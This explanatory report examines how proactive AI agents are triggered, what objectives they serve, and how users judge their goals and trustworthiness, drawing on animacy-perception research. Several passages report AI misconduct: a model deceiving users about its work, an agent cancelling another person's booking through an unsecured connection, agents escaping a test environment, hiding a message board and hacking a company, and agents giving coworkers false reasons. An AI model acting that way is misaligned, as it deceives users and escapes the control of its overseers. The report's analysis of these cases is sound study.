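# Self-initiated behavior in AI agents and how users judge their goals

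## How AI agents come to act without being asked

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, uses other software to search websites, edit files, send email and pay for things. A chatbot produces text and leaves any further action to the user. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the example of a work email. A chatbot can help draft it, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out an answer and send it.

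Until recently, AI programs ran only when someone typed a request, and then stopped. Several of the agents that companies released to the public in 2026 run around the clock, keep records about their users, and send messages or take actions without being asked. A person who receives such a message has to work out why it came, what the agent is trying to achieve, and for whom. People do this partly from what they know about software and partly from habits they formed by judging other people. How far those habits mislead them depends first on what happens when an agent sends a message unprompted.

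### Initiative, persistence and long tasks

Self-initiated behavior, or initiative, is a message or action by an AI agent that does not immediately follow a user request. A proactive agent is designed to take initiative. A persistent agent keeps running and retains memory between conversations. Most products now combine the two, though a simple reminder app sends messages unprompted and stores almost no information between them.

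Carrying out a long task is different from acting without being asked. In July 2025 OpenAI released an agent that could take a request, such as planning and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four, and work through websites on its own computer until the task was done. The model chose many of the steps, but they all followed from a request the user had just made. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes the product as "proactively choosing" among its skills, so "proactive" in a company's announcement may mean only that the agent chooses how to do a task.

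*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity slightly differently from this report, as anticipatory behavior that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request". If someone tells an agent in May to send a news summary every morning at eight, the summary that arrives in October counts as initiative in this report, because no request immediately preceded it. It falls outside the paper's definition because the user did ask once. The difference matters for how people judge agents, because whoever wrote the schedule knows why the summary came, as long as they remember writing it.

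### What sets off an unprompted action

A language model does nothing between runs. Software gives it text, it generates more text (which may include commands to other programs), and it stops. Every unprompted action therefore needs a trigger, meaning the event, schedule or model decision that caused it.

The mechanism is easiest to see in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves and message through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its public documentation describes a function called the heartbeat, which works as follows.

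1. A timer fires, by default every thirty minutes.
2. The software checks whether a run is worth its cost. It skips the run if the hour falls outside the times the user has allowed, if the agent is busy, or if the user's checklist file exists but is empty.
3. It assembles the text the model will work from: standing instructions, normally the earlier conversation, and the checklist, which might contain a line about looking for urgent email.
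4. It adds a prompt telling the model to follow the checklist strictly and to reply with a fixed acknowledgment if nothing needs attention. This prompt goes into the slot that normally holds the user's own words.
5. The model generates a reply. If the reply is the acknowledgment plus no more than 300 characters, the software throws it away. It treats anything else as an alert and delivers it, provided the user has chosen a destination.

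In this loop, the model responds to a prompt just as it does in ordinary chat. Its message looks spontaneous because a timer sent the prompt and the user did not see it. OpenClaw's web chat hides heartbeat prompts and bare acknowledgments from the visible history, although the underlying transcript may keep them. By default, the timer fires 48 times a day, so a user who gets two messages sees them arrive at apparently well-chosen moments but does not see the 46 runs that produced no message. Where the messaging app allows it, the software also shows a typing indicator during the run, so the user can see the agent "typing" before an unexpected message.

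Even small talk can come from an instruction. According to the documentation, an occasional "anything you need?" message comes from the line "Checkup sometimes on your human during day time".

An outside event can replace the timer. When an email arrives, a price falls or a background job finishes, the program watching for that event starts a run and gives the model a description of what happened. Google's help page for its agent, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, gives the example of a delayed flight. The user writes the condition in advance, and if the flight is delayed, the agent notifies the user and proposes a new itinerary.

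Oh and colleagues list "autonomous review" by the agent as a trigger alongside user requests and external events. In OpenClaw, that review takes place inside a run that a clock or an event has already started, and the model decides whether to generate an alert or the acknowledgment. The model can still have wide latitude. If the checklist file is missing, the heartbeat runs anyway and the model decides what to do. Users can also add an instruction to rewrite the checklist whenever it becomes stale. A later message may then result from a line that the model itself wrote weeks earlier, based on a conversation the user has forgotten. A person permitted this and a clock still starts each run, but the user would have some trouble reconstructing the cause.

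### How separate runs come to look like one agent

A model's parameters, the numbers set during training, ordinarily stay the same from one run to the next, so anything that carries over must be stored outside the model until software feeds it back in. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources of this material. A newer OpenAI system, Dreaming, assembles much of it without being told to. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, Dreaming synthesizes information from earlier conversations and revises the result as the user's life changes, and OpenAI concedes that users cannot see all of it.

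Suppose a user mentions in March that a friend cannot eat nuts, and the software saves the remark. In June, a dinner appears in the user's calendar and triggers a run. The software retrieves the remark and adds it to the model's input, and the model generates a nut-free menu. The remark sat unused in a database until June, but to the user, the assistant seems to have had the friend in mind for three months.

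In OpenClaw, the processes that run under one agent's name can be only loosely connected. To save money, a user can run each heartbeat in a fresh session without conversation history, which cuts the text for a run from about 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) to between 2,000 and 5,000. The user can also assign heartbeats to a cheaper model. The resulting message still arrives in the usual chat, but if the user replies, a different model working from different text may answer.

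### When an agent should speak

An agent triggered every half hour must decide when not to act. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of research on always-on assistants such as smart glasses and background software, organizes the field around the rule that an agent should intervene if and only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected harm of interrupting.

Let *p* be the probability that the user needs the help, *B* the benefit if so, *C* the cost of the interruption, and *F* an extra cost, in annoyance and lost confidence, when the help turns out to be unnecessary. The agent should then speak when

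*pB* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*F*.

In an invented example, an email moves a meeting, and there is a 30 percent chance that the user has missed it. If so, a warning from the agent would save 20 minutes, which makes the expected saving 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes. Interrupting the user's concentration loses 4 minutes, so the agent should speak if that is the only loss. But if a needless warning wastes another 3 minutes, the expected loss rises to 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 6.1 minutes, and the agent should keep quiet. At lunchtime, an interruption loses only 1 minute. The user may have read the email by then, so the chance that they missed it has dropped to 20 percent. The expected saving is now 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes and the expected loss is 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 minutes, so the agent should give the warning.

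Small adjustments to quantities that nobody measures well changed the answer twice. The formula also doesn't specify whose benefit *B* is. If the company running the agent valued the contact at the equivalent of 2 minutes and counted that too, the morning total would be 8 against 6.1, and the agent would interrupt. The user would see the same polite warning whether or not the company's benefit was counted.

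An analysis finds that two bodies of work have approached this rule almost without citing each other. Research on interruptibility between 1999 and 2017 rigorously modeled the drawbacks of interrupting people, when no software could do much with the opportunity. The proactive agents of 2024 to 2026 can do far more, but their designers have rediscovered these drawbacks only in pieces, such as false alarms, mental load or computing expense. Mobile health researchers can learn good timing by randomizing when an app intervenes and then measuring a validated outcome. General assistants have no such agreed outcome, so there is no shared, validated reward to train them against. OpenClaw's default prompt includes an instruction to stay silent if nothing "needs attention", but no estimate of drawbacks or benefits.

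An agent can also do the work now and present it later. Oh and colleagues distinguish when an agent works, when it shows the result, and how far it goes, which can mean preparing material without presenting it, suggesting something for review, or executing without further confirmation. They tested 23 combinations of model and surrounding software on ten simulated scenarios, each lasting seven to ten days. Even the strongest agents struggled to put off work that competed with what the user was doing. Skill at the task correlated only weakly with good timing (r = 0.31) and with going as far as the user wanted and no further (r = 0.34).

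In one study, thirty people judged scenarios in which an agent helped without being asked. Participants often rejected help that competed with their current work but accepted the same sort of help overnight, even when it needed correcting. Their trust fell sharply if the agent even once went further, or less far, than they preferred, although the task had come out correctly, and later good behavior did not always restore it. A scenario study this small is weak evidence about daily life with an agent, but it suggests that users judge an unrequested act by more than its result.

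### The products in late 2026

OpenAI's ChatGPT Pulse, a forerunner from September 2025, offered users material before they typed anything. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) quotes Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications, on helping people "even when you don't think — or know how — to ask". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase* reports that Altman has since described constantly running, proactive AI as the phase after chatbots and agents.

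The product of that phase is dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* (September 29, 2026) presents as "always-on agents" and as an extension of the user. According to the Japanese edition of the announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), each dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and learns its user's preferences from feedback, and the real value shows when finished work arrives before the user has thought of asking. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, it finds that a television the user recently bought now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. When asked for approval, the user learns what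 is about to happen, and in this case the price drop makes the reason for the timing clear.

Meta launched Muse in the United States three weeks earlier. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that it is free for most uses and that users can name their agent and create an avatar for it. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and returns when something changes or when it needs approval. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details the user mentioned only once. For example, it might turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys something, and a second agent, the Sentinel, must approve anything sent from the machine to the internet. Users can also inspect what Meta calls a complete audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans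 to do.

Google's Gemini Spark leaves more of the initiative with the user. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) describes it as working "under your direction". Users write schedules that run at a set time or when an event occurs, for example to check card statements for hidden subscription fees. A separate feature, Daily Brief, compiles a morning digest from email and calendar for people who opt in. According to Google's help page, Spark asks for confirmation before it sends messages, changes data or makes purchases, and a work panel shows completed and planned steps and the files used. Google also warns that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline.

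OpenClaw lets users read and edit the trigger itself, an option that none of the three companies describes in quite the same form. It can also send the model's reasoning in a separate message, so that users can see "why it decided to ping you". This feature is off by default, and OpenClaw cautions that it can reveal more internal detail than people want. On the whole, OpenClaw and the three companies tell users more about what an agent did, or is about to do, than about why it acted at that moment.

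### What an agent is set up to bring about

A system objective is what an agent is actually set up or trained to achieve. It can come from the user's request, the instructions of the operator (the company that runs the agent), or training, and all three may contribute to a single unprompted message.

The user's request is the part users know best, though with a persistent agent it may be a standing wish from months ago or something the software inferred from stored conversations. The company adds the operator's instructions to every run, usually out of the user's sight. They might tell the agent to keep alerts short, ask before spending money, or introduce the product's features to newcomers. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home writes most of these instructions themselves, on top of the project's defaults.

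Siegler (2026), an investor who likes these products, reports in the column *Profoundly Proactive* that a new assistant called Instinct messages people from the start to tell them what it can do. Siegler thinks this helps people who don't know where to begin and is the key to keeping them using such services. The same message can therefore help a confused user and serve the company's interest in retaining a customer, though the user may not be able to tell the second purpose from the wording.

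A company's commercial interest becomes part of its agent's system objective only if it shapes the agent's instructions or training. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. Meta also states that Muse does not share conversations with Meta's advertising systems. The funding plan gives Meta a reason to want users to buy things, but neither statement shows whether that interest has shaped Muse's instructions or training.

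Training is the hardest source to inspect. Developers first train a model to predict text and then adjust it by rewarding some outputs over others, which leaves it with tendencies that no one specified and that its makers may not want. According to the same summary, OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Training is the most likely origin of this behavior, since users had not asked for it and OpenAI withdrew the model over it. Users would find such a tendency difficult to spot in an agent that works overnight and reports in the morning.

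### Minds, goals and trust

A goal attribution is a user's belief about what an agent is trying to achieve and for whom. It is correct when it matches the system objective. Psychologists and philosophers have several other terms for how people interpret machines, and these terms differ in meaning in important ways.

Mind perception is judging that something can plan and act (agency) or that it can feel (experience). Anthropomorphism is broader and means ascribing human traits, motives or feelings to something that is not human. The intentional stance, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it has them. For example, a chess player who thinks "the computer wants my queen" often predicts the next move correctly and need not suppose that the computer wants anything.

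The same shortcut works for agents, up to a point. A user who thinks "My dot wants to save me money" can predict fairly well that the agent will request a refund. The shortcut would fail if the agent's instructions also favored purchases that paid the operator a commission, even if the user attributed no feelings to the software. Another user might find an agent charming and half alive while knowing exactly who pays for it. Being wrong about whether an agent has a mind is therefore a separate error from being wrong about its objectives, and experiments are needed to find out whether one tends to lead to the other.

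Trust needs a similar division. In their 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, the engineering researchers John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They divided the grounds for trust into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether they had the user's interests in view). Oh and colleagues measure trust in proactive agents through understandability, technical competence, reliability, personal attachment and faith, none of which explicitly refers to why someone built the agent.

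Over-trust means relying on a system more than its competence or purpose warrants. In the earlier example of the television refund, the user can check the agent's performance in a minute by looking up the price. Its process is harder to check, since the alert might have come from a nightly scan of receipts, a rule the user once wrote, or a shop's promotional email. The message contains almost no evidence about the agent's purpose, because an agent built only to save its owner money and one built to keep its owner shopping could both have sent it. A run of correct and welcome alerts gives the user good grounds for relying on the next price check, but much weaker grounds for letting the agent choose the next television.

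## Four views of what initiative does to users' judgment

Suppose an agent tells its user, unprompted, that their internet bill has gone up by $15 a month, that a rival sells the same service for the old price, and that a cancellation letter is ready to send. There are four main views of how the user is likely to judge the agent. The first is that the user sees a considerate mind in the agent and trusts it too much. The second is that the user is annoyed and trusts it too little. The third, which some philosophers would hold, is that the user is right to think the agent wants something and can be wrong only about what it wants and for whom. The fourth is that the agent's initiative may hardly matter if the message's friendly wording and the company's advertising for the agent have already settled how the user sees it.

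### Initiative misleads

The argument for this view is that users usually cannot see what triggered an unprompted message, so they have to supply a reason for it. They explain it by wishes and concerns, as they would explain a person's act. Software that seems to have wishes of its own also seems to have a mind, so users trust its motives as well as its competence, as they would a thoughtful person's.

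*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews an evolutionary explanation of the habit. Justin Barrett, who studies the cognitive origins of religion, argued that people detect agents too readily because missing a real one is much worse than imagining one. Running from a bush that the wind has moved wastes a minute, while ignoring a hidden predator can be fatal. If one rustle in 200 is a predator, and being caught is 10,000 times worse than a needless run, then the expected harm from staying put is about 50 times that from running. It is therefore better to run every time, even though 199 runs in 200 are needless. Lisdorf later extended the explanation from agents to purposes, arguing that people look for an intention behind an ambiguous event.

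This explains why someone might see a mind behind an unexplained message, but not why they would trust it, because detecting a predator is a reason to flee.

In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), then head of Microsoft AI, lists eight ingredients from which developers could soon build a system that seems conscious but isn't. Three concern initiative. First, developers could reward a model for several things at once, such as satisfying curiosity, until it appeared to have drives, which a casual observer would struggle to distinguish from goals set by someone else. Second, an agent looks deliberate when it splits a vague task into steps and works around obstacles. Third, the fewer approvals an agent needs, the more its behavior suggests "some kind of real, conscious agency". If so, asking users to confirm a purchase protects their money and also reminds them that they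 are in charge of the agent.

Suleyman links trust to another ingredient, memory. He thinks reliable recall shows users that the system works and strengthens their sense of talking with someone who persists over time. But trust is a side issue in the essay. He mainly fears that people will come to believe AI is conscious and campaign for its rights. He also uses "autonomy" to mean freedom to set goals and use tools, which is broader than sending the first message, and he calls these capabilities desirable if developers handle them well.

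In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, picks tools and decides when to continue, and at the highest it writes and runs new code. They argue that risk grows as users cede control, and that humanlike behavior adds to the danger by inviting over-reliance and misplaced trust, especially since a system that is usually right is more likely to mislead people when it is wrong.

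Their scale does not measure initiative, however. A simple program at the lower levels can send unrequested reminders all day, while a coding agent at the top may start only on request. The argument is also more about how much damage misplaced trust can do than how much of it there will be. In one of their examples, a system monitors a refrigerator and buys food without its owner's knowledge. Someone who wrongly trusts a program that only lists missing groceries loses very little, but the same level of trust in one that orders them could cost real money.

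### Initiative makes users wary

People tend to wonder what a stranger wants when the stranger does them a favor they didn't ask for. The view that AI agents provoke the same reaction is mainly an inference from incidents and research on unwanted help, rather than a particular author's position.

The message about the internet bill could offend the user by revealing that the agent has been reading bank statements, or by seeming to imply that the user cannot manage a household budget. The rival supplier might also be paying for the recommendation, and a user who gets no explanation may imagine worse drawbacks, which psychologists call phantom costs. Much of the unrequested contact people have had from software was advertising, fraud or attempts to lure them back to an app, so suspicion is reasonable at first. In the scenario study by Oh and colleagues, a single overstep sharply reduced participants'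 trust.

Real agents have also given people grounds for suspicion. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) cites a widely reported case from August 2026 in which a man asked whether his agent could move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The agent did so by canceling another member's reservation through an unsecured connection to the booking system. The man had not asked for this, and the agent could not undo it. This was overreach within a request, not initiative, but anyone who has been through it will probably read the next unprompted message more carefully.

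Users can be wary of an agent without seeing a mind in it. Someone who suspects that a commission is involved may be thinking only of the company, whereas someone who feels slighted treats the agent as having an opinion of them. Mitchell and colleagues also mention the possibility that almost-human agents cause unease. A user could therefore see a mind behind the message, as Suleyman fears, and trust the agent less because of it.

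Trusting an agent too little is a mistake only if the agent deserves more trust, and it is harder to notice than trusting it too much. Users who follow a bad recommendation eventually get a bad result, so incident reports will contain many errors of this kind. They will contain almost no cases of a user who mutes the agent after its first message, keeps paying the extra $15, and never learns about the refunds it would have found.

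### Ascribing goals is mostly correct

The philosophical defense of the user's habit comes from Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can take the physical stance and calculate the thing's behavior from its materials and the laws of physics. One can take the design stance and assume that it will do what its maker designed it to do, which is how anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. When the design is too complicated to work through, one can take the intentional stance, which means working out what the thing ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then expecting it to act accordingly.

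Freire and colleagues describe this stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system really is. Dennett made the stronger claim in 1981 that any system whose behavior the strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He argued that predictive success is the only way to confirm that a system is a believer, and he applies the strategy even to thermostats.

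OpenClaw's heartbeat shows where each stance is useful. The design stance predicts when the agent will run, because a timer starts each run. The intentional stance predicts what the agent will write about an inbox. Assuming that "it wants to warn me about urgent mail" works quite well, while nobody can make the same prediction by tracing the model's parameters. Only the timer is active between runs, so a user who imagines the agent worrying about them then is misapplying the intentional stance.

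Dennett's recipe can go wrong when the predictor works out what a system ought to want, because this requires already knowing the system's purpose. For people, Dennett starts from a familiar list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. There is no such list for an AI agent, so a user may assume it wants whatever a good friend would want.

#### Evidence that agents have goals

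Some agents have written goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses simulated characters, each run by a language model with a stored stream of memories. One character started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The paper proposes that the best candidate for a desire in such an agent is a sentence in its memory beginning "You desire that". By this standard, the OpenClaw line about checking up on "your human" is close to a desire that the owner can edit.

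*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test for identifying an agent's goal when nobody can read it. If guaranteeing an outcome in advance changes the agent's behavior, that outcome was one of the reasons for the behavior. For example, when asked whether a person with a suspected heart attack should chew aspirin, OpenAI's older model GPT-4 said to call an ambulance. When the question added that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended the aspirin. Getting help to the patient was therefore an intended outcome of the first answer.

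In a second demonstration, GPT-4 had a hidden instruction to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked about breakfast, the model posed a riddle about a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already contained the word, it instead agreed that a banana was a great choice. A user who saw only the riddle might correctly infer that the model had a goal, but reasonably mistake that goal for making breakfast fun or healthy.

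The same test would work in the internet bill case. An investigator could arrange for the operator to receive its commission whichever supplier the user chose, then check whether the agent's recommendation changed. Users can't run this test themselves.

Philosophers who defend this vocabulary disagree about how far it extends. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein separate representing the world from being disposed to act on it. As evidence of representation, they cite a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could tell from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Goldstein and Levinstein find such evidence strong, but consider it an open question whether chatbots behave stably enough for goals to be the best explanation of their behavior. They note that Herman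 Cappelen and Josh Dever go further, arguing that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

Stability is harder to assess in a persistent agent, because its goal can stay in a stored instruction while the operator replaces the underlying model. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, including goal-directedness, planning, learning and autonomy, rather than a yes-or-no property. They count a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up as a modest kind of agent. They add that humans still set most of the final goals of AI agents. Freire and colleagues call such a system an "agentic tool", which can act on its own while its objectives remain grounded in human design and use. If that is right, the goal an agent pursues usually belongs to a person or a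 company.

#### The objection that behavior is not intention

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lessons from a Chimp* that researchers studying "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers do not want, are too quick to call behavior intentional. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those projects seemed to succeed until the psychologist Herbert Terrace documented every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

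Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the AI research: striking anecdotes, missing control conditions and words such as "pretending" that the results do not justify. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another was better, would presumably waver too, and no one would be alarmed. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor whose performance as a gangster reveals little about what the actor wants. They say they want better methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

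The objection also applies to ordinary users, who judge from a few memorable messages and have no control condition. But it matters less when the question is whom an agent serves. A researcher looking for hidden tendencies can disregard the banana riddle because the agent was just following an instruction, but that instruction is what the person at breakfast needed to know about.

In September 2026, commentators argued publicly over the language used to describe AI agents' behavior. According to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*, 1,200 OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment in July, built a secret message board and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the episode as a history of rising and falling "civilizations". The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that agents follow their code the way water runs downhill. The economist Christian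 Catalini saw no evil intent, only agents solving the kind of problem they had repeatedly been trained on. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which helped analyze the agents' messages, replied that it is extremely hard to describe what happened without humanlike language.

Catalini's description drops the malice but keeps the goal. Seth's comparison to water running downhill drops the goal too, but the test from *The Reasons that Agents Act* gives a reason to doubt it. GPT-4 stopped hinting once the user had said "banana", whereas water runs downhill even if the pond at the bottom is already full.

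One can also describe an agent's conduct and leave its intention open. Taraz and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if it systematically tries to cause a false belief, regardless of what, if anything, it intends. In their simulated office, 135 agents pursued a user's private wish to avoid a colleague, and 107 of them gave others false or misleading reasons. A coworker given such a reason would be misled whether or not the agent intended it.

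### Initiative matters little

People saw minds in computer programs long before programs started conversations. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, did little more than turn its users' typed remarks into replies, yet some users credited it with understanding. Freire and colleagues call the tendency to see a mind behind coherent, responsive language "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. According to *LLMorphism* (2026), people do this because treating fluent speech as a sign of a mind was a good rule for most of history, when only humans produced open-ended, meaningful language.

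Presentation can add to the effect. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that an interface's metaphors can reinforce or counter people's tendency to see the system as a person. Meta lets users name their agent and give it an avatar before it has done anything unprompted. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle go further, arguing that agency is something observers attribute to a model in particular social settings, not a property inside it. They warn that companies gain from encouraging this attribution, because talk of "agentic" systems can shift blame from the firm to its software.

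The claim that initiative makes no difference is an inference, and none of these works shows it directly. It rests partly on experiments on autonomy and apparent sentience, and partly on how well language alone explains the effect. Even some proponents of the opposing view make points that support it. Suleyman lists language and an empathetic personality first among the ingredients, and Mitchell and colleagues accept that humanlikeness can arise at the lowest level of autonomy.

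A smoke alarm acts without being asked, at a moment nobody chose, and on a matter of life and death, but no one thinks it cares about them. If it said "I was worried about you", some people might. The example is not quite decisive, because everybody knows what sets off a smoke alarm. Initiative might affect users' judgment only when the cause is hidden and the message is in fluent language, as is normal with the agents of 2026.

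### What users would lose without it

If initiative does mislead people, companies could remove it, but this would have a drawback. Mitchell and colleagues quote Aristotle's fantasy of instruments that did their own work "at the word of command or by intelligent anticipation". Chatbots already work on command, but acting by anticipation requires initiative.

Chai and Railton argue that agency lets systems and their users do things that passive software can't. A driverless taxi would be useless if passengers had to specify every turn, and it couldn't consult anyone in time to avoid a collision. An agent asked to buy a cinema ticket can check showtimes, reviews and the user's past preferences without separate instructions. Suleyman similarly holds that an agent is less useful when someone must spell out more of its intermediate steps. Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, quoted in Scientific American's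 *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, expects agents to free people from mundane tasks so they can focus on relationships, personal growth and better decisions.

Most of these examples support giving an agent latitude within a task someone has requested. The distinct benefit of initiative is help the user didn't know to ask for. For example, a user who hasn't noticed that their internet price has risen won't ask for a comparison of suppliers. Chai and Railton add that the features that make agency useful also make it risky, so designers can't expect to remove all of the danger without losing some of the benefit.

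### Where the views part

A simple experiment would separate several of these positions. A company could send the message about the internet bill unprompted to half of a group of users, and give the other half the same message when they ask, "Is there anything I should know?" If users take initiative as a sign of a mind, those who received the message unprompted should more often describe the agent as having its own aims. If their judgments depend almost entirely on the agent's language, the two groups should do so about equally often.

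Perceiving a mind in an agent is separate from trusting it. People who see the most intention in the agent might be the quickest to send the cancellation letter, or the most likely to suspect a catch. They could also trust the agent's skill more and its motives less.

The experimenters could also test whether users read the agent's goals correctly, by asking both groups who benefits if they switch suppliers and comparing the answers with the agent's actual instructions. Dennett's argument gives reason to expect that users will predict the agent's everyday behavior well, but much less reason to expect that they will identify a commission they have never heard of.

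The remaining disagreement is over remedies. The company could add a line explaining that a nightly scan of bank statements had found the price rise. This should help a good deal if the trouble is that users don't know what prompted the agent to act. It would do little for a user who suspects a hidden payment and wants to know who profits. Freire and colleagues are also doubtful, because people may respond to a machine as a mind even when they know it is a machine. If so, a truthful label would leave the impression of a mind intact, and a designer would have to change how the agent speaks and behaves.

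## Which cues make people see intention in things that have no mind

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which two triangles and a disk moved in and around a rectangle. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) reports that all but one of roughly 30 viewers described a human drama in which each shape had motives and feelings. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (Parovel, 2023) adds that viewers called the shapes aggressive, shy or brave, and that their stories were remarkably similar. Heider later wrote that the film, seen only as movement, was "a chaos of juxtaposed items", and that motives gave it a structure.

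The film showed that people can see intention in things with no face or voice. It could not show which features of the movement were responsible, because the shapes started moving on their own, changed speed, chased each other and acted out a plot all at once. Later experimenters tested these features separately to find animacy cues, which are features of behavior that make an observer see something as alive. One of these cues, starting to move without a push, is the closest thing in such films to an AI agent's initiative.

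### Movement without a push

The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte showed observers rectangles that stretched and contracted like a caterpillar. Parovel recounts that the observers were surprised and described a crawling animal without prompting. Michotte wrote that living movements look like "activities of which the object itself seems to be *the source*".

Crawling rectangles still resemble a particular animal, so in 2000 Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman used a simpler display, in which one small object changed speed and direction once on an empty background. The more it accelerated and the more sharply it turned, the more alive it looked. Torabian and Grossman (2023) report in *When shapes are more than shapes* that, in the same study, a short line looked more alive when it turned to point along its new path than when it kept its old orientation. Circles, which cannot visibly turn,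 also looked less alive than the turning line.

The usual explanation is that an object that speeds up without being hit must have its own source of energy. This explanation also fits some odder results that Parovel reviews. Dots moving upward look alive more often than dots falling at the same speed. Among objects moving at a constant speed, the faster ones look more alive, even when the difference in speed is an illusion. The experimenters reasoned that friction would slow an ordinary object sliding across a surface, so one that keeps moving fast is probably driving itself.

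The impression that a moving object is alive comes in degrees. In *Parametric animacy percept evoked by a single moving dot mimicking natural stimuli*, Schultz and Bülthoff (2013) controlled a dot's movement with an equation. Changing one number in the equation made the movement gradually more lifelike, and viewers' judgments changed gradually too.

Infants respond to some of the same cues. In *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants*, Träuble, Pauen and Poulin-Dubois (2014) showed 35 infants pairs of pictures, such as a dog and a truck, then covered both with a screen that turned them into identical gray shadows. One shadow crossed the display, either in a straight line at constant speed or with four changes of speed and three turns of about 45 degrees. A panel then slid away to reveal the dog or the truck. The infants looked for an average of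 4.54 seconds when the picture did not fit the movement and 3.19 seconds when it did, and 30 of the 35 looked longer at the mismatch. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign that something has violated an infant's expectations. The shadow that changed speed and direction also always pointed along its path, so the experiment does not show which of these three differences the infants used.

Newborns can distinguish an object that starts moving by itself from one that does not, but only if they see it start. Parovel reports that they show no preference when the object is already moving as it emerges from behind a screen.

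### When something visible explains the movement

When a dot turns in empty space, nothing nearby could have caused the turn. Tremoulet and Feldman (2001), in *Motion, context and animacy*, added a stationary white rectangle to such a scene. Participants watched 750-millisecond films in which a white circle changed course once, and rated how alive it seemed from 1 to 7. If the circle reached the rectangle as it changed course, people tended not to see the change as intentional. They gave the circle high ratings when it turned and then headed straight for the rectangle.

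In the films, people discounted the circle's change of course after it collided with the rectangle, whether or not the circle followed the path that Newton's laws predict.

*The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality* (Tremoulet and Feldman, 2006) reports three more experiments that tested both effects. In the first, a stationary dot in the moving object's path raised the ratings, apparently because the object seemed to be reacting to it. In the other two, the object struck a paddle, which was stationary in one and moving in the other. Ratings fell when the collision seemed to account for the object's motion. Tremoulet and Feldman conclude that seeing something as alive involves, and may require, crediting it with some minimal mental capacity.

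People sometimes see an object as moving itself even when it visibly collides with something. In films that Parovel describes, a disk moves down and then up again, one or more times. It appears to bounce if it rebounds as a ball would, but people see it jump if it clearly gains energy over several cycles. They seem willing to accept one impact that explains the motion badly, but not a series of them.

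For an AI agent, the trigger corresponds to the paddle. OpenClaw's web chat hides the timer's prompt, so the user sees the agent's message but not what triggered it. The message also usually refers to something in the user's life, such as a bill or a calendar entry, which resembles the dot in the path because it gives the agent something to react to. If these results carry over to software, the hidden trigger and the topical message both encourage the user to see intention, and showing the prompt would discourage it.

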